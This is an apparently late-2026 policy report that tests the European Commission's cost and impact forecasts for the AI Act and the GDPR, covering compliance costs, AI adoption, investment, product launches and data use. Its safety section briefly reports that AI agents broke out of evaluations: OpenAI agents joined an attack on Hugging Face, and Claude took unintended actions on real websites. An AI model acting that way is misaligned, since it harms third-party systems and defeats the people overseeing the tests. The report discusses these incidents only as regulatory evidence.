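| Delay the high-risk rules until standards or other support exist | €68–204 million | No, the estimate assumed that standards would exist |
| Simplify paperwork for companies just above the small-business limit | €2.5 million | Yes |
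| End registration of systems exempt from the high-risk rules | €0.15 million | No, legislators added the exemption later |

The simpler paperwork is the only change that reduces a cost the Commission had estimated in 2021, and the predicted saving of €2.5 million looks too high. Officials started with 38,000 companies and said that 41% of them use AI, a third of those users develop it, and the rules affect a tenth of those developers. That gives about 520 companies, but the officials used 1,250, apparently because they forgot to apply the 41%. The corrected saving is about €1 million.

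The delay spares companies from having to comply before the standards are ready, which would have cost more than the 2021 estimate. It may bring costs back down to that estimate, but not below it. The saving lasts only for the period when companies would have had to comply without the standards, so it is not a permanent annual gain, although the Commission lists it as recurring.

The literacy duty had applied since February 2025, so the Commission had some evidence of actual spending on it. In its survey, 54% of respondents said that uncertainty about the duty had caused them extra costs, even though they already trained their staff. About 36% put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and 8% at more than €100,000. Nearly half of the companies surveyed had more than 750 employees, so officials assumed a much lower average of €1,000 and multiplied it by the 222,750 companies that use AI.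 There is no direct support for the €1,000 figure in the survey. Assuming €500 or €2,000 would have been as easy to defend, and would have halved or doubled the largest item in the table.

If the €222.75 million figure is roughly right, though, a duty that nobody had priced cost about three-quarters as much as the midpoint of the 2021 estimate for all the high-risk rules. The Commission also expected this cost to grow, reaching €1.24 billion a year if 75% of companies used AI by 2030, an official EU target.

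The Commission proposed to let all small and medium-sized companies run a simplified quality management system, an option that the Act had reserved for the smallest. It calculated that about 7,000 more companies would benefit, but gave no figure for what they would save, even though it listed the change among those whose savings it could estimate. The Commission had left quality management out of the 2021 total, so it had no official figure to reduce.

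### The total with revised inputs

The table starts from mid-range values of the Commission's assumptions: €65 billion of investment, a 10% high-risk share and compliance costs of 4.5%. It then changes the inputs, first one at a time and then several together. For the missing standards, it uses the Commission's figure of 34%.

| Inputs | Annual compliance cost |
|---|---|
| Middle of the 2021 assumptions | €290 million |
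| High-risk share of 18% | €530 million |
| Wage of €40 an hour | €370 million |
| No harmonised standards | €390 million |
| Investment of €30 billion | €135 million |
| 18% share and €40 wage, with investment of €30–65 billion | €300–660 million |
| The same, without standards | €410–880 million |

The revised total is therefore about €300 million to €900 million a year, compared with the published €100 million to €500 million. The ranges overlap, and using a lower high-risk share or the count of companies would reduce the revised figure. But the better-supported corrections, to the wage and the high-risk share, both raise the cost. The Commission's estimate was probably too low for the rules it described, though by far less than a factor of ten.

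The same exercise suggests that Mueller's prediction of €10.9 billion for 2025 is too high. Assume that 18% of systems are high-risk, that companies pay the full 17.2% with nothing subtracted for what they would have spent anyway, that higher wages raise all costs by a quarter, and that standards are missing. With investment of €65 billion, compliance would then cost about €3.4 billion a year, less than a third of his figure.

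Quality management could still change the estimate. At Renda and colleagues' prices, building a quality management system from scratch would cost €85,000 to €165,000 per company, excluding outside audits, which most providers won't need. If a fifth of the Commission's 7,425 companies had to build one, the total would be €126 million to €245 million, mostly in the first year or two. Nobody knows whether a fifth is the right proportion, and a survey of how many providers already have such a system would improve the estimate more than pricing the work by the hour again.

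Data on actual compliance costs will take time to gather. The European Commission plans to evaluate the Act in 2029, but by the end of that year the high-risk rules will have applied to the listed uses for only about two years and to products for less than a year and a half. The Commission's guidelines generally call for three years of data.

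## What the AI Act was expected to do for adoption, investment and safety

The European Commission predicted that the AI Act would make people trust AI more, that companies would therefore use more of it, and that member states would have no reason to pass separate laws. Critics predicted that investment would fall and that founders and products would go elsewhere. Business use of AI in the EU has grown about two and a half times since 2021, but from a far lower level than the Commission believed, and the Act probably had little to do with it. Most of the leading American developers signed the Act's code of practice instead of leaving, and the best-known delays in launching AI products in Europe were mostly due to other laws. The Act's effect on safety is still unknown.

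### How many companies use AI

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission wrote that more than half of EU businesses would probably be using AI within two years. It relied on an Ipsos survey of 9,640 companies in 30 European countries, in which 42% said they already used at least one AI technology and another 18% planned to adopt one within two years.

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, finds that a much smaller share of companies with at least ten employees use AI. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) gives Eurostat's figures as 7.65% for 2021, 8.06% for 2023, when the Commission's two years ended, and 13.48% for 2024. The share reached 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026).

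Most of the error was in the starting point. Ipsos counted purposes such as process optimisation, anomaly detection, process automation and forecasting, each reported by 10% to 13% of companies. Software with fixed rules can do much of this, and the Commission noted at the time that most AI systems were still rule-based. Official surveys instead ask about particular techniques. CSO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a release from Ireland's statistics office, defines AI as systems that use technologies such as text mining, machine learning or deep learning to predict, recommend or decide. A shop whose program reorders stock when supplies run low might have reported using AI to Ipsos but not to the statistics office.

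Survey estimates of how many companies use AI still differ widely. The official share of German companies using AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Bitkom, a technology industry association, puts the share at 57% in *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) describes an EU survey of small and mid-sized companies, which found that 42% use AI or "algorithmic management", meaning digital systems, sometimes using AI, that help managers organise work.

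| Survey | Year | Companies using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 30 European countries | 2020 | 42% |
| Official statistics, EU | 2021 | 8% |
| Official statistics, EU | 2025 | 20% |
| Official statistics, Germany | 2026 | 37% |
| Industry association, Germany | 2026 | 57% |
| EU survey, small and mid-sized companies, including algorithmic management | 2026 | 42% |

The official series is the best guide to the trend because its questions are similar each time. Comparing only the first and last rows would hide the change over six years. If the EU share grew in 2026 as Germany's did, it is now around 30%.

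The Commission could have started from a more accurate figure. Mueller, whose estimate of the Act's cost was much too high, put business use of AI at about 7% in the same year, close to Eurostat's figure. The Commission used its forecast to argue that AI already affected Europeans on a large scale, and did not present it as an effect of the law. The error therefore suggests that the Commission misjudged the market, but doesn't show whether the Act increased adoption.

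### Did the Act increase adoption?

The European Commission expected that under the AI Act, users would trust AI more and buy more of it, and suppliers would know what the law required and so develop more products. The Commission thought trust would matter most for high-risk systems.

The timing doesn't fit either explanation very well. Adoption hardly moved between 2021 and 2023 and then rose quickly, after ChatGPT and similar products had made AI much easier to use. The Act entered into force only in August 2024, and suppliers have had little of the promised certainty because the high-risk rules were postponed and most standards are unfinished. Companies may have responded to the law in advance, but that seems unlikely to have caused such a sharp rise.

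Differences in adoption within the EU also suggest causes other than the Act. In 2024, 7.9% of companies in Cyprus used AI, compared with 13.5% across the EU, although the same law covers both. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) reports that 28% of large companies already used AI in 2021, compared with 8% of all companies. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, found that small and medium-sized companies lagged behind in every country she studied. According to The Brussels Times, high costs and a shortage of skills are the main obstacles to wider use.

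An evaluator would need a similar country outside the EU that asks companies the same questions to isolate the Act's effect. Eurostat publishes a comparable figure for Turkey, 7.41% in 2025, but Turkey's economy differs too much from the EU average for a convincing comparison. Britain would be a better match if its survey used the same definition.

Trust in AI may have fallen. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed people in 47 countries. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, people had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it, even as they used it more. This weakens the assumption that companies and consumers need to trust AI before they adopt it. It doesn't refute the Commission, because trust might have fallen further without the law, and the high-risk rules might still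 raise it.

### National laws and national staff

The European Commission wrote that with the Act in place, "no Member State will have an incentive to introduce additional legislation". The one exception it gave was a government that wanted to regulate another type of AI but could not persuade the other governments to add it to the high-risk list.

Italy passed an AI law, Law 132, in September 2025. The law covers the use of AI in health care, employment, the professions and the courts, requires parental consent for children under 14, and makes it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes. Taken literally, the Commission's prediction was wrong. But underlying it was a concern that conflicting national rules would split the single market, and the Italian law states that it adds no obligations to those in the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models. A company that sells recruitment software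 in Italy and France therefore still follows one main set of product rules, although its Italian customers have some extra duties.

The Commission planned to count national laws that would fragment the market. The count requires judgement, because the Act itself requires every member state to legislate on penalties and supervisory authorities. It is also especially important to compare the count with what would have happened without the Act. In 2021 the Commission reported that Belgium, Sweden, the Netherlands and Portugal were considering their own binding AI rules, and a German advisory commission had proposed a system with five levels of risk. If even two of those countries would have passed broad laws without the Act, one modest Italian law is a good result for the single market.

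The Commission estimated that each member state would need 1 to 25 full-time supervisory staff, depending on what it already had, which comes to 27 to 675 people across the EU. For comparison, it noted that data protection authorities usually had 20 to 60 staff in small member states and 150 to 250 in large ones, with about 700 in Germany.

Nobody seems to have published a total for the staff now working on the Act. The figures should exist, because the Act required governments to report their authorities' money and staff to the Commission by August 2025 and every two years after that. Many governments were late in naming the authorities, so early numbers would probably understate the staff needed. A country with three supervisors in 2026 may have needed only three, or it may not have hired the rest yet. The Commission's range is also so wide that few countries are likely to fall outside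 it.

The Commission expected an EU-level coordinating body to need about ten staff. The unit for general-purpose models has 36, but it enforces a chapter that came after that estimate, so its size doesn't show whether the estimate was accurate.

### Investment and founders

Mueller predicted that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. That is close to the 17.2% that full compliance would add to the cost of an average system, so he may have treated each euro spent on compliance as a euro lost to investment. If he did, his mistake about coverage applies here too. With 10% of systems high-risk, the loss would be under 2%, plus whatever companies would have spent on projects they abandon.

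The European Commission gave no figure of its own for the effect on investment. It wrote that compliance costs would make AI projects less attractive, that higher demand would make them more attractive, and that the result would depend on the balance. Any change in investment would be consistent with that prediction. More specifically, the Commission wrote that companies might shift investment from high-risk uses to others. It also wrote that they would have no reason to move development abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to meet the same requirements to sell in the EU.

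Actual investment is a poor test of either side's claims. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2024) found that private AI investment in the EU and Britain fell by 14.1% in 2023, while it rose by 22.1% in the United States. These figures don't establish that the coming law reduced investment, because investment in China fell by 44.2% in the same year and the European figure includes Britain, which the Act does not cover. In September 2025, a month after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply, the French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion, but one large deal can't show that the Act has not deterred investment. Estimates of total AI investment in the EU differ so much in their definitions that an effect of 20% would be undetectable.

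Mueller also expected a "brain drain" as founders found it easier to start companies elsewhere. The Commission's reply is more convincing about products than about people. A founder who moves from Berlin to Boston must still comply to sell a high-risk system in Germany, but she can sell to Americans first and put off the European market for years. In a 2022 survey of 113 European AI start-ups by appliedAI and several national AI associations, 16% said they were considering giving up AI development or moving outside the EU. Companies can easily say this without acting on it, especially while a law is still under negotiation. A better test would follow a group of start-ups and compare relocation rates between those with high-risk products and those without. Any difference could still have other causes. Medical start-ups, for example, may move for access to American hospitals.

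### Products withheld from Europe

Launch delays are easier to document than lost investment, but companies often give vague reasons for them. They also have an interest in blaming a law they want to change.

Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its models that handle images as well as text, citing the "unpredictable" regulatory environment in Europe. Axios reported that Meta's concern was data protection law rather than the AI Act. Meta released Llama 3.2 that September under a licence that barred European companies from using the versions that handle images. Data protection law also delayed Google's chatbot Bard and Meta's AI assistant in Europe.

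OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, but not in the EU, Britain or Switzerland. It brought Sora to the EU and Britain about two months later. The AI Act does not apply in Britain or Switzerland, so it is unlikely to have been the only reason for the limited launch.

Britain is a useful comparison because it kept most of the EU's data protection law after leaving the union but has neither the AI Act nor the Digital Markets Act. If a product is late in both places, data protection or a shortage of computing power is the more likely cause. If it reaches Britain on time but the EU late, as Apple's features did, the cause may be one of the two newer laws. A researcher could compare launch dates in the United States, Britain and the EU for every major AI product to see whether the EU's lag behind Britain grew after August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began.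 The cases above all began before that date, so at most they show companies reacting to the AI Act in advance.

### The cost for general-purpose models

The Future Society, an advocacy group, published the most detailed early estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put them at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment needed to build a model. The estimate was based on the European Parliament's draft, which was stricter in several respects than the final law.

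The estimate has three parts. Internal tests of a model trained with 10^24 operations would take five extra staff three months and cost €362,500 at San Francisco salaries. Outside evaluators would cost about €101,000. Documentation and a quality management system would add €360,000, a figure based mostly on the Commission's 2021 figures. The group assumed that internal testing would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in training compute, and that documentation and quality management would cost the same for every model.

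| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The share falls because compute grows a hundredfold from the first row to the last, while compliance costs less than double.

The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, counted the full price of the chips and other hardware towards each model, although a developer can use the same hardware for many models. This makes compliance look like a smaller share of the investment. If ten models shared the hardware equally, the investment in a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would fall from €234 million to about €61 million, and compliance would rise to about 1.6% of it, which is four times the published share but still small.

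A delay could cost more than the tests. The group assumed four months of internal testing for a model at 10^25 FLOP. If testing began only after training and delayed the launch by those four months, €234 million would sit idle. At a 10% annual cost of capital, that would cost the developer about €8 million, eight times the direct cost of compliance. Developers can avoid much of this cost by testing during training. The estimate also leaves out fines, legal disputes and the work of summarising training data for copyright holders. No developer seems to have published what it has spent on compliance, so the estimate has not been checked against real costs. Its main conclusion, that compliance costs little compared with building a frontier model, would hold even if the true cost were several times higher.

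### Who signed and who refused

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The next month, more than 150 executives of European companies signed an open letter warning that the draft Act could drive innovative companies abroad and make investors withdraw.

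The Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all such models, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk. Companies that sign can use the code to show they comply with the Act. By early August the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers did not sign.

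These decisions contradict the prediction of a general exit, but they are weaker evidence that the rules are easy to comply with. Signing the voluntary code added little to what the law already required of companies, and the Commission had promised signatories a more cooperative start to enforcement. Refusing to sign did not take Meta out of the EU market, where the Act applies to its models either way.

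On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months later, there is little evidence of how enforcement affects developers. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. A large fine or an order to withdraw a model would give developers a much stronger reason to leave than the paperwork has.

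### What is known about safety

The European Commission expected the Act to reduce deaths, injuries and damage caused by AI, as well as discrimination by systems such as recruitment software. It listed indicators for judging the law later, but did not estimate how large these reductions would be.

| Intended result | Indicator chosen in 2021 | State of the data in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More investment and innovation | AI investment; share of companies using AI | Good for adoption, poor for investment |
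| A single market | Public trust in AI; number of fragmenting national laws | Scattered surveys; no established count |
| Better enforcement | Recalls and withdrawals of AI systems | Too early for high-risk systems |
| Safety and fundamental rights | Serious incidents and breaches, in total and as a share of systems and citizens | Too early for high-risk systems |

The Commission chose a poor indicator for enforcement. It treated fewer recalls as a better result, but an authority that inspected nothing would also have no recalls. A rise in recalls during the first years would more likely mean that inspectors had started work.

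Incident reports have a similar problem. Companies had no general duty to report AI incidents before the Act, so there is no earlier count to compare with, and the number of reports will rise when reporting begins even if AI becomes safer. Dividing incidents by the number of systems in use would help, but only if that number is known. For recruitment software, evaluators could do without incident reports by sending matched fictitious applications through the same products before and after December 2027, though they would need to start soon to get a usable baseline.

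The best-known incidents of 2026 involved AI agents that broke out of tests. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

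It is unclear whether the incidents show that the Act failed. Its duties for the most capable models, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks, had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until after the July attack. The Act also may not cover such tests. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption excludes them, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the incidents reveal a gap in the law's coverage and are not evidence of how well its duties work where they apply.

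Even if the Act clearly covered the tests, a handful of incidents could not show whether it had made incidents rarer. Suppose that serious incidents would happen independently of each other, on average four times a year without the law and twice a year with it. A year with exactly two incidents would then be 27% likely if the law works and 15% likely if it doesn't, which is weak evidence even though the supposed effect is large. In reality nobody knows either average, both change as companies run more agents, and a disclosure requirement may reveal incidents that would otherwise have stayed secret. The developers' own records would be more informative. If they showed that a company had isolated its tests more strictly to comply with the Act, that would be evidence of a benefit even in a year with several incidents.

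## What GDPR did to firms' costs, data and computing

The AI Act is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on companies, but the GDPR has applied since May 2018. In 2012 the European Commission predicted that the GDPR would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year, because they could follow one law instead of 27. That figure left out most of the cost of complying, and nobody seems to have measured the saving since. Economists have instead studied what companies did with their data. The most detailed study found that European companies cut the data they stored by 26% and their computing by 15%, relative to similar American companies. Machine learning depends on both, but very little of the research covers AI companies directly.

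### How the Commission reached €2.3 billion

Under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, each member state had its own data protection law, so a company with branches in several countries had to follow several laws. In its 2012 impact assessment, the European Commission assumed that adapting to each additional country's law cost a company €5,000 every five years, or €1,000 a year. Half of this paid for ten hours of legal work, and the rest for translation and clerical work.

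To count the companies affected, officials started with the EU's 21 million businesses and assumed that the directive imposed real work on 42% of them. In a survey, 21% of retailers sold to consumers in other EU countries. Officials applied that share to every industry, and assumed that half of these companies also had a branch, an agent or some other presence abroad. That left 88,217 companies with a presence in one additional country, 264,649 in two or three, and 573,407 in at least four. Counting two countries for the middle group and four for the last gives the gross saving:

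(88,217 × 1 + 264,649 × 2 + 573,407 × 4) × €1,000 ≈ €2.9 billion a year

The Commission also expected companies to save money because they would no longer have to notify authorities of routine data processing. It weighed these savings against three new costs.

| Change | Calculation | Effect on costs |
|---|---|---|
| One law instead of several | As above | −€2,911 million |
| No routine notifications | 650,000 × €200 | −€130 million |
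| Demonstrating compliance | 8.8 million companies × €200, every three years | +€582 million |
| Clearer information for individuals | 8.8 million companies × €100, once | +€882 million |
| Reporting data breaches | 1,000 × €20,000 | +€20 million |
| Net | | −€1,557 million |

The net figure matches the one in the assessment's annex. The better-known figure of €2.3 billion apparently comes from spreading the one-off cost of €882 million over five years.

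The number of companies is hard to believe. The Commission counted about 250,000 companies with 50 or more employees in the EU, yet it assumed that more than twice that many companies had a presence in at least four other member states. One of the two surveys behind the 21% covered only companies with more than ten employees, while over 90% of European businesses are smaller. If 250,000 companies had a presence abroad, in the same average number of countries, the gross saving from having one law would fall to about €790 million and the net saving to about €140 million.

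The Commission's estimate of the cost per country may also have been too high. It consulted a panel of 383 small and medium-sized companies, of which only 78 had ever paid for legal advice on data protection. Of the 63 that gave an amount, 45 had paid €700 or less, compared with the €2,500 the Commission assumed for each additional country. Officials also assumed that the new law would remove every difference between countries' rules, but the final version leaves some choices to national governments, such as the age at which children can consent to online services.

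The Commission planned to survey companies periodically about the time and money they spent complying with other member states' laws. Such a survey could have tested the prediction, but none seems to have produced a comparable figure.

### The costs left out

The annex covers the costs of *information obligations*, such as telling people how a company uses their data or reporting a breach to the authorities, and excludes all other compliance costs. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2012) makes this limit fairly clear by describing the saving as "purely in terms of administrative burden". But the main assessment also calls it an "overall net saving", which is easy to mistake for the effect of the whole law.

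The largest cost that the Commission estimated separately was for data protection officers, who oversee a company's compliance. A full-time officer would cost €80,000 a year, so hiring one at each of the EU's 40,000 large companies would cost €3.2 billion a year. The Commission assumed, without giving evidence, that 90% of these companies already had someone doing the work, which reduced its estimate to €320 million. If about 70% of large companies had needed to hire an officer, the cost would have cancelled the €2.3 billion saving.

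The Commission assumed that about 9,800 companies with fewer than 250 employees across the EU would carry out risky processing, and that each would pay €1,000 a year for outside help. Companies must also make an assessment before risky processing, and the Commission estimated that a small assessment would cost €14,000, a medium one €34,500 and a large one €149,000. It never estimated how many companies would need one, so there is no total. It also didn't estimate the cost of changing software or of finding and deleting data.

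Britain's Ministry of Justice objected in 2012 that the Commission did "not properly quantify" the cost of compliance, as Out-Law's *Data protection reforms underestimate costs for business, says Government* reported. The ministry's own assessment that November put the net cost to Britain alone at £100 million to £360 million a year. The ministry accepted that a single law would bring some savings, but called the Commission's figure of €2.3 billion a significant overestimate.

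Britain and the European Commission disagreed most about small companies. The Ministry of Justice's *Government response to Justice Select Committee’s opinion* (2013) estimated that 42,000 small and medium-sized companies in Britain would need a data protection officer, at a total cost of £30 million to £180 million a year. That is more than four times as many companies as the Commission expected to need outside help in the whole EU. The ministry also expected people to ask companies for copies of their data 25% to 40% more often once requests were free, at a cost of £12 million to £37 million. Britain wanted a looser directive instead of a regulation, so it had a reason to emphasise the costs.

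SIRA Consulting's *Summary and conclusions* estimates that the draft GDPR would slightly reduce the cost of information obligations for Dutch businesses, from €1.7 million to €1.5 million, but raise their other compliance costs from €71 million to between €1.1 billion and €1.5 billion. Counting only information obligations would therefore have shown a saving. The range is wide because nobody yet knew how much documentation the draft law required. The consultancy gives no period for these amounts.

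All these forecasts concern the 2012 draft, which legislators changed over the next four years. For example, they dropped the rule that every company with more than 250 employees must have a data protection officer, and instead made the requirement depend on what a company does with data.

### What companies spent

Evidence on compliance spending is poor. Jiménez Hernández, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cites costs of about €1.7 million for small and medium-sized companies and more than €70 million for large organisations. He attributes these figures to the consultancy Accenture and to an annual survey by the accounting firm EY and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Accenture and EY sell compliance advice, and a survey of privacy professionals mostly reaches companies that handle enough personal data to employ one.

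The lower figure, €1.7 million, is too high to be typical of smaller companies. The Commission counted about 1.56 million EU companies with 10 to 249 employees. If each had spent that much, the total would have been about €2.7 trillion, roughly a sixth of the EU's annual output.

CNIL notes that most of the spending was a one-time initial cost. It also argues that critics cannot complain of both high compliance costs and weak enforcement in the same country. But both could be true if careful companies spent heavily while others ignored the law. Surveys of privacy staff would mostly reach the careful ones.

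In 2025 the European Commission estimated that the banners asking website visitors to accept cookies cost €1.64 billion a year. It assumed that 4.1 million websites show a banner and that each spends €400 a year on it, a figure based on a 2014 estimate and adjusted for inflation. A business association told the Commission that a medium-sized publisher spends €100,000 to €500,000 a year. Most of this cost comes from an older law, the ePrivacy Directive, which requires websites to ask for consent, although the GDPR made the standard for valid consent stricter.

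The Commission also valued the time that people spend on the banners at €3.4 billion to €5.6 billion a year. It started from €11.2 billion, the value at full wages, and counted leisure time at 30% to 70% of that. The upper estimate does not match these percentages, because 70% of €11.2 billion is €7.8 billion. That year the Commission described savings from simpler data protection rules as extremely difficult to calculate, although its 2012 annex had stated the saving to the nearest euro.

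### Less data and less computing

The best evidence comes from records of what companies did. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses customer data from one of the world's largest cloud computing providers. It measures storage in gigabytes and computing in core-hours (one processor core running for one hour), without relying on what companies remembered or chose to report.

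According to MIT Sloan, the comparison covers thousands of companies from July 2015 to March 2020. The researchers used server location to separate companies that operated in Europe from American companies that had no European consumers and were outside the GDPR's scope. They excluded multinationals, which would have belonged to both groups, and compared the two groups using difference-in-differences.

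Demirer and colleagues found that the European companies reduced storage by 26% and computing by 15% relative to the American ones. The European companies may still have stored more data each year. If the American companies doubled their storage, for example, a European company that fell 26% behind would still have increased its storage by 48%. A chart in NBER's *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements* shows a gradual decline over seven quarters, which suggests that companies kept adjusting long after the law began to apply.

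Computing fell even though the GDPR does not regulate it directly, because a company that keeps less data has less to process. The researchers modelled a company that combines data and computing to produce something useful, such as a sales forecast, and found that the two are strong complements, meaning that neither can easily replace the other. Storage fell further than computing, so European companies ended up using roughly 13% less data for each unit of computing.

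GDPR makes data more expensive to hold, because companies have to secure it, document it and delete it on request. Demirer and colleagues' model implies that the law raised the cost of data by 22%, based on how much companies cut back. Because data is a small part of most companies' costs, this raised total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%.

These figures imply that data accounts for roughly 0.5% to 3% of production costs. A machine-learning company's costs could rise much more. If data made up a fifth of its costs, a 22% increase in the cost of data would raise its total costs by about 4%, unless it found a way to use less data.

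The study's lowest estimate, 0.1%, would amount to €15 billion across the EU's annual output of about €15 trillion. That is more than six times the €2.3 billion saving that the Commission predicted. The comparison is rough, because cloud customers probably use more data than the average company, but the predicted saving would offset the added cost only if the average effect were less than a sixth of that estimate. The GDPR therefore probably raised companies' costs overall, even if it did reduce the paperwork of working across borders.

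All the study's data comes from one provider, so a company that moved files to its own servers or to another provider would appear to have cut back. The 22% figure depends on the model as well as on the records. The two groups' trends may also have differed without GDPR, since American companies may have been adopting data-heavy methods faster for other reasons. Excluding multinationals makes the comparison cleaner, but it removes the largest AI developers. The study period also ends more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

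Legislators wanted companies to collect less data, so they intended some of the fall in storage, and not all of it should be counted as damage. The records measure only gigabytes, so they cannot show whether a company deleted old customer files it never used or data it needed for a new product.

### Profits, investment and apps

The effect on profits seems to have been modest. Frey and Presidente compared companies around the world by their exposure to the European market. According to CNIL, they found in 2024 that profits at technology companies in the EU fell by 2.1%, while sales did not fall. In a 2022 version of the study, they estimated the fall in profits at about 8%, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

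Studies of new companies and products found larger effects. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States. In the first months after the law began to apply, the EU had about 18% fewer deals a week relative to the United States, and the average deal raised about 40% less. Some investors may only have postponed deals until they saw how authorities would enforce the law, and a few months of data are not enough to distinguish postponed deals from lost ones.

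*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the law caused about a third of the apps to leave the store and halved the number of new apps. CNIL attributes these results to Google Play's own actions. The objection is serious because the study relies on changes over time within a single store, so a clean-up by Google in the same period would look like an effect of the law. But the fall in new apps is harder to explain by a clean-up of old ones.

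The law may also have helped the largest companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside suppliers of advertising, analytics and similar tools. A week after the law began to apply, websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, notably Google and Facebook, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. By the end of 2018, both changes had disappeared for suppliers as a whole but persisted among advertising suppliers.

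Much of this research covers online advertising, which depends on personal data more than most industries do. CNIL warns that applying such results to manufacturing or traditional services would overestimate the cost of compliance. It also cites two studies of online businesses. Lefrere and colleagues found no negative effect on content websites in the EU compared with those in the United States. Results from Aridor and colleagues suggest that companies may collect data on fewer people but get more use out of each remaining customer's data.

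### AI companies and patents

Only a few studies measure AI directly. CNIL cites research on AI patents by Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024) as an example of how GDPR's net effect on innovation could be statistically insignificant. According to CNIL, the law may have shifted innovation away from uses that exploit personal data and towards technologies that protect privacy. An insignificant result does not rule out an effect, since the data may be too noisy to reveal one. Patents are also a poor measure of progress in AI, because developers often publish their methods or keep them secret instead of patenting them.

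Bessen and colleagues (2020) surveyed AI start-ups for *GDPR and the Importance of Data to AI Startups*. Those with European customers were more likely to have created a position to deal with the law and to have moved resources to compliance. This confirms that the law imposed compliance costs on them, but not that they built fewer or worse products. The survey would also have missed founders who gave up on a start-up idea because of the GDPR.

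No study seems to have estimated how many models European developers would have trained without the GDPR, or how good those models would have been. The cloud records could help if researchers separated AI companies from other firms and tracked the use of specialised training chips. For now, the case that the GDPR held back European AI rests mainly on the general fall in data and computing, and on the assumption that AI companies responded at least as strongly as other firms.

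### The benefits

In 2012 the Commission expected people to trust online businesses more and buy more from them if privacy improved, but it gave no figure for what better privacy would be worth. It noted that fewer than four in ten Europeans trusted shops, phone companies and internet companies to protect their data.

CNIL, which enforces the GDPR in France, has since estimated that the law avoided €585 million to €1.4 billion in losses from identity theft. Even the top of that range is well below the €15 billion suggested by the cloud study's lowest estimate, but comparing the two doesn't show whether the law was worthwhile, because identity theft is only one of the harms it addresses. CNIL says that few researchers have tried to measure the law's benefits. It cites studies that found better cybersecurity among compliant companies, and one that found operational benefits for American financial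 companies.

Researchers can also ask people what privacy is worth to them. CNIL cites a 2021 estimate that British consumers would value more control over their data at £1.1 billion a year. That control would be in addition to the GDPR's protections, which already applied in Britain, so the estimate does not measure the law's own benefits. People may also give one answer in a survey and another when a website offers them something in exchange for their data. CNIL notes that researchers can observe such choices directly in field experiments, but nobody has yet combined the results with the costs to companies to estimate the law's overall effect.

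## Whether GDPR restricted machine learning as predicted

European companies stored less data and used less computing once the GDPR applied, but hardly anyone had made numerical forecasts of either change. Predictions about machine learning made between 2016 and 2018 were mostly about legal requirements. Researchers and lobbyists expected the law to make companies explain automated decisions, have people review them, erase training data on request and ask permission before reusing data. One well-known researcher wrongly predicted that it would make deep learning illegal. A right to an explanation emerged nearly seven years after the law began to apply. The largest conflict was over whether developers may collect personal data from websites and social networks to train general models, an issue that had barely featured in the forecasts.

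### The provisions in dispute

Article 22 covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan. A company may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

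Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. The phrase "explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, part of the law's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates no rights by itself.

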